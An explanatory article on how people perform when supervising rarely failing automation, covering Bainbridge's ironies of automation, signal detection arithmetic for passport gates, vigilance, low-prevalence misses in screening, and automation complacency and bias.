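# How people perform when they supervise automated systems that rarely fail

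## What is left for people to do when a system runs itself?

When people supervise automation, a machine carries out a task and a person stays responsible for it. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise refineries and power stations, and border officers supervise gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph. An operator is anyone who watches an automated system, reviews its decisions or stands ready to take over from it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied operators since the middle of the twentieth century. The hardest cases are systems that work correctly almost all the time. Their operators usually have very little to do, but a great deal depends on how well they respond when the system fails.

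### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of this problem. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate partly to remove an unreliable operator, but the more advanced the control system becomes, the more may depend on the operator.

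She argues that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Nobody has designed these leftover tasks as a job, and the operator may get little support in doing them. Designers also make mistakes that later show up as operating problems. In practice, the operator is left to monitor whether the automatic system is working and to step in, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

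Taking over from an automated system requires manual and cognitive skills that supervising it does not exercise. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas a novice makes the output swing around the target. The judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may therefore handle the plant like a novice, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own last correction. Later experiments examined how much skill people lose in practice. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not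 be expected to have.

The operator who steps in also doesn't know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who must act at once has no time to do so. By then something has already gone wrong, so a less skilled operator has to do a task that needs more skill than usual.

Watching a system is harder than it looks. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

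Asking someone to check a computer's decisions creates a further difficulty. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so an operator cannot verify its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since human judgement that was too poor to make a decision is a doubtful standard for approving it. This part of her argument is weaker than the rest. A checker who is worse than the machine on average can still catch some of its errors if the two make mistakes on different cases and the checker has time to look. Her conclusion holds for fast control loops, but much less clearly for a clerk who has time to review a file.

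She still saw a role for operators. Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, she wanted it to shut down automatically. Where it cannot stop, as with an aircraft in flight, she wanted people to practise emergency responses thoroughly and automatic systems to handle any failure too fast for people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But she recognised that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, and that making the computer fail more often to keep people alert would only teach them to distrust it.

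She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony. Operators get practice from their daily work when alarms are frequent, at no extra cost to the employer, but when a plant hardly ever needs intervention, the employer has to provide all of their practice through training. Employers have little reason to pay for this training, because an operator's lack of preparation rarely shows when the system rarely fails.

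### What later reassessments found

Accident investigators have since seen several of these predictions come true. Barry Strauch, a retired employee of the US National Transportation Safety Board who had worked on some of its investigations, reviewed a series of cases in *Ironies of Automation* (2018), a tribute to Bainbridge's paper with the same main title. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may set the process into oscillation, and this happened on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and his deputy had given the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state. When alarms went off, they raised the limit on how sharply the ship could turn and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship begin to turn harder than he could explain, so he switched the system off and steered by hand. Each of his corrections made the swings larger, until the ship heeled by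 24 degrees and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured.

Strauch also found three crews who left airspeed to the autothrottle on the approach to landing and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in New York in 1984 and Amsterdam in 2009. In San Francisco in 2013 it worked as designed, but something the pilots did had switched it to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the manufacturer had not told airlines that this could happen. The error recurred even though investigators had published the earlier cases and the industry had read them.

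Cases picked because they fit a theory show that the mechanism is real but not how often it operates, because nobody counts the flights on which a pilot noticed the speed and corrected it. The strongest evidence on the other side is the fall in accidents, which Strauch himself reports. When the 1983 paper appeared, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year; when he wrote, the two most recent fatal ones dated from 2013 and 2009. He attributes the improvement to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, and to new warning systems for terrain and other aircraft. Automation can therefore make a system safer overall while leaving the operator worse prepared for the failures that remain. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley, whom he cites, calls this the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become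 less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

Interest in the argument has grown. Read and Waterson (2023) counted 2,826 citations on Google Scholar in *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an anniversary editorial for the journal *Ergonomics*, up from the 1,800 that Strauch found in late 2016. In the same issue, Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the original warnings still apply to AI and adds five ironies, including the difficulty of understanding an AI system and of seeing its limitations.

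### Monitoring, review and takeover

Someone who runs a continuous automated process has two duties, monitoring and takeover. Monitoring means watching a system that acts by itself, in order to notice when it goes wrong. Takeover means assuming manual control of a task that the system had been performing. Many automated systems instead produce separate decisions, one traveller or one suitcase at a time, and the work they leave for people is review, which means judging single cases that the system has already decided or flagged.

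Automated passport gates can create all three roles. An officer who watches a row of gates from a console is monitoring, and an officer at a desk who deals with people the gates have refused is reviewing. Takeover happens when the gates break down and officers must check everybody by hand. Border agencies divide these roles differently, and one officer may hold two at once.

People fail at these jobs for different reasons. Nothing prompts the person who monitors, so the difficulty is noticing a problem at all, and the half-hour limit applies here. A reviewer gets a prompt and a definite question, and keeps exercising judgement, although on an unusual selection of cases. Lost practice mainly threatens takeover, which also allows the least time. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed and are less effective under time pressure,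 which counts in favour of review. But review can also be wasted effort. She cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to do the checking as well.

### How to count the errors

In both review and monitoring, the main task is to tell targets from everything else, whether the target is a weapon in a bag, a fault in a plant or an impostor in a queue. An observer can miss a target by passing it as normal, or raise a false alarm by treating a normal case as a target. In identity checks, a miss is called a false accept (the gate lets an impostor through), and a false alarm is called a false reject (the gate refuses the rightful holder of a passport).

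How many of each an observer makes depends partly on sensitivity, meaning how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets at all. It depends also on the decision criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before saying "target". A nervous officer and a relaxed one may see equally well and differ only in the criterion: the nervous one misses less and accuses more honest people. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), separates the two. If H is the share of targets that the observer flags and F the share of normal cases wrongly flagged, then

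d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. An observer who guesses has a d′ of zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine. In its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), the European Union's border agency, Frontex, set two design targets for passport gates: a false accept rate of 0.1% or less and a false reject rate of at most 5%. A gate that just meets them flags 99.9% of impostors and 5% of honest travellers, which gives a d′ of about 4.7. Suppose the airport wants shorter queues and relaxes the criterion until the gate refuses only 1% of honest travellers. Sensitivity has not changed, so the gate must miss more impostors. Under the textbook assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the false accept rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Lowering both error rates together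 would require a better camera or algorithm.

Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain the target an officer is looking for. It is distinct from sensitivity and criterion, and automation changes it drastically.

### A worked example: impostors at a passport gate

In this illustrative example, ten million travellers use a set of gates, and 100 of them are impostors carrying somebody else's passport. The number of impostors is invented, but the error rates are Frontex's targets.

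| Group | Honest travellers | Impostors | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who arrives at the gates | 9,999,900 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Refused, and referred to an officer | 499,995 | 99.9 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| Accepted | 9,499,905 | 0.1 | 1 in about 95 million |

The gates refer about 500,000 of the ten million travellers to officers. About one in 5,000 of those referred is an impostor, twenty times the rate among all arrivals. Suppose the officers recognise 90% of the impostors and wrongly suspect only 1% of the honest travellers. They will catch 90 impostors and suspect about 5,000 honest people, so about 98 in 100 of their suspicions will be mistaken, and officers who learn from experience will learn that their suspicions are usually wrong.

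An officer who monitors accepted travellers is in a far worse position. Only about one in 100 million travellers is expected to be a wrongly accepted impostor. *Performance Measurement in ABC and Surveillance Scenarios* (2014), a set of slides by the consultancy Accenture, reports 563,719 gate transactions in January 2014 at four Heathrow terminals and one at Gatwick. At that rate, an officer who watched every gate in all five terminals would wait almost fifteen years on average for a single case.

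Real referral desks are busier than the one in the example, because gates also turn people away for reasons unrelated to their faces. Accenture describes a set of 216,546 documents in which 3.41% were not electronic passports and another 1.20% failed a security check, partly because certificates from the issuing country were missing. If honest travellers with such problems joined the same queue, the queue would nearly double, and the officer would meet one impostor in almost 10,000 people.

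The 0.1% is the least reliable number in the example, and it is probably too low. Frontex recommends measuring false accepts by comparing each traveller's live face with the passport photographs of the last ten travellers, over at least 30,000 such comparisons. This pairs strangers who happened to travel at about the same time. A real impostor looks for a passport whose holder resembles him, and a gate will accept a chosen lookalike more often than a stranger. Altered photographs can also defeat the check, because the gate compares the live face with the picture stored on the passport's chip. If somebody applies for a passport with a picture blended from two faces, the authority issues a genuine document, its security features pass inspection, and both people may match the photograph. Published figures do not show how much higher the real rate is. The agencies that worked with Accenture did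 not want their matching error rates made public, and the firm would say only that these were in line with Frontex's targets.

The share of impostors who get through matters much more to the officer watching accepted travellers than to the one reviewing referrals. If that share were 10% instead of 0.1%, again as an illustration, the reviewing officer would hardly notice, because one in about 5,600 referrals would be an impostor instead of one in 5,000. The number of impostors among accepted travellers would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, but the officer watching those travellers would still have to pick out one face in 950,000.

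### People as the source of safety

The argument so far treats the operator as a component with poor specifications. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, objects to this view. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces it to the discipline's founders, who judged people by the standards of machines and found them fallible. Training, procedures, design and automation then all served to reduce human variability, people's tendency to do the same job differently each time. Hollnagel and Dekker call this variability "an indispensable asset". Designers work from an imagined version of the job, which always differs from the real one, so someone has to adjust for the difference.

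One of Hollnagel and Dekker's examples comes from operating theatres. Hospitals had installed new equipment for monitoring heart patients, but as delivered it did not let staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians therefore relabelled channels, reset sensors and rebuilt the display by hand, and the staff came to call the result the normal screen. No accident report would mention these adjustments. The objection has force here, because researchers who learn from accidents see when people failed but almost never when they quietly made a bad design work. Hollnagel and Dekker add that in unusual situations, breaking the rules can be safer than following them.

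Hollnagel and Dekker's objection only partly answers Bainbridge, and they do not offer it as a refutation. They adopt her definition of an irony and agree that advanced systems depend more on people. Bainbridge did not want to make operators more uniform either. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The papers differ in emphasis, with Hollnagel and Dekker stressing what people can contribute and Bainbridge the conditions they need to do so. The theatre staff handled their equipment every day, knew what was wrong with it and had time to prepare. Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose down, and concede that the pilots in both had little chance. The first crew did not know that the software existed. Adaptability also cannot help the officer who watches accepted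 travellers, because he has nothing to adapt to until he notices the one face in millions.

The paper argues from cases and gives no count of how often human variability rescues a system or how often it does harm. Human variability did harm on the *Crown Princess*, where the second mate acted on his own reading of a situation nobody had foreseen, and the ship rolled further with each correction.

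## Why do people miss things that rarely appear?

Two effects make it hard for an officer to spot one impostor among millions of accepted travellers. People detect less the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce, even in a short session with unlimited time to study each case. This is called the prevalence effect. Both occur during a long shift at a quiet post, but they need separate treatment because a rest break can restore tired attention but cannot make impostors more common.

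### Watching for a long time

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge quoted goes back to an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could watch a screen before he began to miss contacts. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved a hundredth of the way around a blank dial every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far, and the volunteer had to respond. The test ran for two hours without a break. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that they got only slightly worse, missing 28% in the last half-hour.

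Psychologists disagree about the cause. Joel Warm and Raja Parasuraman treated attention as a limited supply that watching uses up. This would explain why people rate vigilance tasks as hard and stressful, and why detection falls faster when signals are faint or events follow one another quickly. Ian Robertson and others blamed underload, arguing that the task is too dull to hold attention, so people's minds wander while they keep responding from habit.

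Neither account explains all the findings. If dullness were the whole cause, people should stay attentive longer on a more demanding task, yet their detection often declines faster. If a supply ran out, only rest should restore it. But when Mackworth's volunteers got a telephone message halfway through asking them to do even better, their detection recovered for a while. Nobody has found a way to measure the supposed supply separately from the performance it is meant to explain.

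Part of the decline may have little to do with attention. The pointer in Mackworth's test moved about 1,800 times in half an hour, and only one movement in 150 was a signal. A volunteer who expects more signals than that will gradually learn how rare they are and become more reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from the late 1960s by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which the probability of a signal affected only the decision criterion. This part of the vigilance decrement would be the prevalence effect, developing as people learn how rare signals are. Field data, such as the four-month study in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, are needed to tell whether baggage screeners decline in the same way at work.

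### Rare targets in a picture that stays put

Mackworth's signals vanished at once, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such tasks from screening, in which an expert examines a complex image that stays on the screen until he moves on. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, but someone reading mammograms can look again as often as he wants, so one might expect rarity to matter much less there.

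People searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. They also became much quicker to answer that nothing was there. Two years later Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage, and misses rose from 20% when half the images contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

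Volunteers in a laboratory lose nothing by overlooking a picture of a hammer, so professionals might do better. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, therefore tested 125 newly trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. The officers judged simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and the officers got no feedback on whether their answers were right. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the officers got feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

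The officers missed more threats when threats were rare, just as untrained people do. After the block with many threats, they also remained more willing to say "target", even though threats were rare again. The fourth block changed both prevalence and feedback and followed three blocks of practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. Even in the low-prevalence blocks, threats were far more common than at a real checkpoint. Still, the study shows that training alone doesn't make screeners immune to the effect of low prevalence.

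It is hard to test people in a laboratory on items as rare as they are in real searches, because collecting enough misses would take an enormous number of cases. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game whose players search X-ray pictures of luggage for contraband. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, which puts the data at about 200 million trials, players spotted 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

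Mitroff and Biggs found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold fall in an item's frequency lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Each kind of item had its own frequency, so a player could find contraband regularly and still miss nearly every instance of one rare kind. Similarly, a reviewer who catches common faults every day could miss a dangerous one they have never encountered.

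The game has weaknesses as evidence. People played it for fun, and missing a stick of dynamite in the game had no real consequences. Players had also had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the misses, although items that rare are unfamiliar in real work too.

### How much evidence to demand

Even a perfectly careful observer who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, so carelessness need not explain all of these misses. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure, gives the exact rule such an observer would follow.

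Every bag or face gives the observer some evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong it is: how many times more probable this evidence would be if the case were a target than if it were normal. Let p be the prevalence. The odds that the case is a target are then p/(1 − p) before the observer looks, and afterwards they are those odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Saying "target" is worth it when the expected cost of a miss is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this says that the best policy is to say "target" whenever

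likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

An observer with a d′ of 2 is good but far from perfect at telling targets from normal cases. On a scale of evidence, normal cases average 0 and targets average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at a point x is then e^(2x − 2). If half the cases are targets and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side of the rule equals 1. The observer should say "target" above x = 1, halfway between the two averages, and will miss 16% of targets. If only one case in a hundred is a target, the right-hand side rises to 99 and the threshold moves to about 3.3. This is well above the average for targets, so an observer who follows the rule will miss most of them.

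| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Targets missed | Normal cases wrongly flagged | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% | 793 misses, 793 false alarms |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 90 misses, 5 false alarms |
| 1% | 10 | 56% | 1.6% | 56 misses, 158 false alarms |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% | 16 misses, 1,571 false alarms |

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, an observer's best strategy at a prevalence of 1% misses 90% of the targets. It produces 95 errors in 10,000 cases, only five fewer than passing every case without looking. Keeping the miss rate at 16% would mean accepting nearly 1,600 false alarms, which is sensible only if a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a miss would have to count 99,999 times as much.

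In the previous section's passport example, the officers at the referral desk caught 90% of impostors and wrongly suspected 1% of honest travellers, which gives a d′ of about 3.6. With one impostor in about 5,000 referrals, the rule makes this the best policy only if missing an impostor counts as about 760 times worse than wrongly suspecting an honest traveller. If the officers treated the two errors as equally bad, their best policy would be to suspect only about eight honest travellers in half a million, and they would miss about 71% of the impostors.

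Missing rare targets can therefore be a sensible response to the odds by someone who does not feel the full consequences of a miss. For society, a missed bomb is far more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But after a false alarm, the officer immediately has to open the bag while the queue grows and the passenger complains. A miss usually doesn't affect him, because he never hears of it. If he sets his criterion by what he feels, he will miss many targets even with good eyesight, and urging him to look harder does not address the cause.

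Changing incentives helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for several targets that differed in prevalence, and unequal rewards improved detection of the rare ones. But prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. This suggests that people do not simply calculate the best criterion from what they stand to gain or lose, and that part of their response to rarity is a habit that changes only slowly when incentives change.

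### Where the target gets lost

The formula describes someone who weighs the evidence and then decides. But a person searching a crowded picture might stop looking before reaching the target, or might notice it and press the "absent" key anyway because they have pressed it so many times. A button for taking back the last answer would let people correct the second mistake but not the first.

On the usual measures, low prevalence mainly changes people's decision criterion. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of around 50% with one between 1% and 30%. At low prevalence, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity, 0.13, was not distinguishable from zero. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger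 shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Correcting for these problems might change the estimate, but an effect this large would probably remain.

A measured shift in the criterion doesn't show what observers were doing when they missed a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that observers had often seen the targets they failed to report. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools among up to 18 separate objects across 1,400 trials, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of trials. No participants received feedback, but half could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer.

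| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before correcting themselves, the participants with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets, much like the others. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Among participants who could not correct their answers, the trials leading up to a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a hit. These participants slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had made one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence mostly causes errors of action, in which people get into a rhythm of answering "absent" and recognise the tool a moment too late.

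The criterion measure cannot settle whether people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence or because they respond too quickly. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, the average rates for participants who could not correct their responses give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, so sensitivity stayed the same and only the criterion moved. This is a textbook criterion shift, although the estimate rests on only a handful of false alarms. Yet if Fleck and Mitroff are right, many of these participants demanded no more evidence than before and simply pressed too soon. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the answers people gave, not how they reached them.

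The title of their paper claims more than the data support. Misses in the group that could correct their responses still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people and each saw just 20 tools in the low-prevalence block, so a real effect of moderate size could easily have gone undetected. The displays were also fairly easy, with separate objects on a white background.

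Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a simulated baggage study whose title states the result: *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. People who watched dashboard-camera clips also missed more than twice as many road hazards at a prevalence of 4% as at 50%, and letting them correct their answers did not remove the difference. Hasty key presses seem to be one cause of misses, and an important one in fast, simple tasks.

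Fleck and Mitroff were cautious about applying their explanation outside the laboratory. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, so they are unlikely to miss things because they have fallen into a rhythm of rapid answers. Baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on an image, which is much closer to the pace in the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff still called the link to baggage screening tenuous, but they recommended that screeners be able to reverse the belt.

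Wolfe and his colleagues originally blamed early stopping. Each correct "nothing here" encourages people to give up the next search a little sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found a target. Eye-tracking supports this in part. Donnelly and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), summarising further eye-tracking work in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, report that searchers often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it as harmless than they would a common one. Early stopping explains the targets that searchers never looked at, but their dismissal of targets they did look at suggests that they require more evidence before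 reporting a rare target.

Speed alone does not explain the pattern either. Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert made targets common instead of rare, putting one in 98% of simulated bags (abstract excerpted in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). People raised more false alarms, but their "present" answers did not get faster, as they should have if people simply rush the answer they give most often. In another experiment, Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too quickly. They slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people may have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search, which is hard to rule out.

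Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that low prevalence shifts two thresholds in an observer, one for how much evidence makes an object a target and one for how long to keep looking. This account fits the eye movements and the result at 98% prevalence better than any single cause does, and Caruso and colleagues describe it as a leading explanation.

Mind wandering, the proposed cause of lapses in the underload account of vigilance, may also contribute. Dewis and colleagues had people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with the T present on either 10% or 50% of them, and analysed data from 60 participants. On a quarter of the trials, they asked afterwards whether the participant had been thinking about the search or about something else. On trials with a target, people who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering, which was associated with more misses. Once the statistical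 models included mind wandering, prevalence itself added little. Dewis and colleagues still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well. Two features of the data support their caution. Participants reported on their attention after answering, so those who suspected a mistake could have been more willing to report mind wandering. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence makes them faster, so something else must produce the quick "absent" answers.

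The prevalence effect is larger when people are told whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues found a criterion shift about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared prevalences of 80% and 20%, and found more misses at the lower prevalence among 106 people who received feedback. Among 98 who did not, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, and false alarms went up instead. In face matching, too, one group of researchers found the prevalence effect only with feedback.

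Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for jobs in which people seldom learn how they did. This is a fair caution about the size of the published figures, but the effect also occurs without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none, and their miss rate was still three times as high when tools appeared in 2% of searches as when they appeared in 50%.

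Many operators find out about their false alarms far more often than their misses. An officer who stops an honest traveller learns of the mistake within minutes, but will probably never learn of an impostor they let through. The same is true of screeners, unless their employer inserts test targets into the images. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. The searchers became more willing to say "target" and found more of the rare targets. Feedback that consists almost entirely of false alarms would presumably have the opposite effect.

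## Does a more reliable system make its supervisor less watchful?

Failures become rarer as an automated system improves, so the prevalence effect alone should make operators miss a larger share of them. Operators may also stop looking at all because the machine is already doing the work, whereas a baggage screener has to look at every image.

Researchers have two names for relying on a machine too much. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. For example, a pilot might stop glancing at the airspeed because the autothrottle controls it. Automation bias means following a system's advice although other available information shows that it is wrong. An example is a pilot who shuts down the engine that a diagnostic display identifies as faulty, while the gauges indicate that the fault is in the other one.

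The idea of automation complacency came from research on monitoring. The idea of automation bias came from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied people using decision aids in the 1990s. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both literatures and argued that the two problems have largely the same cause. In their account, an operator with several things to do shifts attention from the task the machine is handling to the tasks it isn't. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to do it again. An operator monitoring a system can then miss a failure. An operator using a decision aid can accept its advice without looking up the facts that would contradict it, or look them up without taking them in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions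 prevented automation bias.

### Watching gauges while doing something else

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the first experimental measurement of complacency in 1993. In a simple flight simulation, volunteers steered with a joystick, managed fuel and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine normally dealt with gauge malfunctions, and the volunteers had to step in when it did not. The routine's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56% for some volunteers and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

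Volunteers using a routine whose reliability alternated caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those using a routine with constant reliability caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures well, and constant reliability made no difference.

This experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and one of the constant routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions. It therefore does not prove that reliable machines make people careless, though people often cite it as proof. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes more direct evidence from later work by Parasuraman's group. People who monitored the engine gauges themselves detected 70% of malfunctions, while people who supervised an automatic system doing the same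 job detected fewer than 40%. Pilots supervising the system detected fewer than 60%. In another of the group's experiments, people detected a smaller share of automation failures when the automation was more reliable.

A routine that is 87.5% reliable still fails every few minutes in such an experiment. Critics objected that the results might not apply to real cockpits, because no airline would accept such unreliable equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman responded in 1996 with a half-hour session in which the automation failed only once, either early or late. Most people noticed the failure if watching the gauges was their only task. Only about half noticed it if they also had to steer and manage fuel, and they were less likely to notice it late in the session.

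Researchers use the term "first failure" for the first error an operator meets after the system has performed correctly for a long time. First failures matter most in practice, but they are the hardest to study because each volunteer can experience only one. An ordinary detection experiment can collect hundreds of responses from one person, while a first-failure experiment records only whether each person noticed the one failure, so its percentages are usually based on a few dozen people.

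Experiments disagree about whether automation makes failures harder to detect, and Gawron calls the evidence sparse and contradictory. In 1977 Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator with no outside visibility, with the autopilot controlling all, part or none of the flight path. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in a direction they were steering by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the opposite in several experiments with a simpler tracking task, where people noticed failures faster when they were controlling the system by hand. To reconcile the two results, William Rouse suggested that controlling a system helps a person notice a failure if the controls give direct clues to it and the task leaves attention to spare. If steering takes all of a pilot's attention, he suggested, handing it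 to an autopilot frees the pilot to watch for failures.

Whether operators notice a failure also depends on what kind it is. Gawron reports a 1968 simulator study by Donald Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 where it slowly pushed the aircraft off course. A caution light reduced misses. Complacency does most harm when operators wouldn't notice a failure without looking for it.

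### Following wrong advice

When an alarm goes off and a decision aid offers a diagnosis, the operator has to decide whether to accept it, rather than notice the problem unaided. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how often people accept a wrong diagnosis, and why. Their 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The students trained for about four hours to find its faults without help, and had to pass a test before continuing. They then worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault and repaired it if they agreed. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on the relevant tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid was not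 perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half the students had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Followed the final wrong one after 5 correct | Followed it after 20 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

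Students who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, they also opened slightly fewer of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, 92% against 97% for students who had seen it fail. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow wrong advice. If anything they did better after 20 than after 5, though with so few errors the difference could easily be chance. Nearly all of the benefit of an earlier failure also came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students who had seen a failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 3 who had not. The experiment supports the common belief that one bad experience makes people more careful, but provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts. Employers have tried to use the effect by including deliberate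 failures in training.

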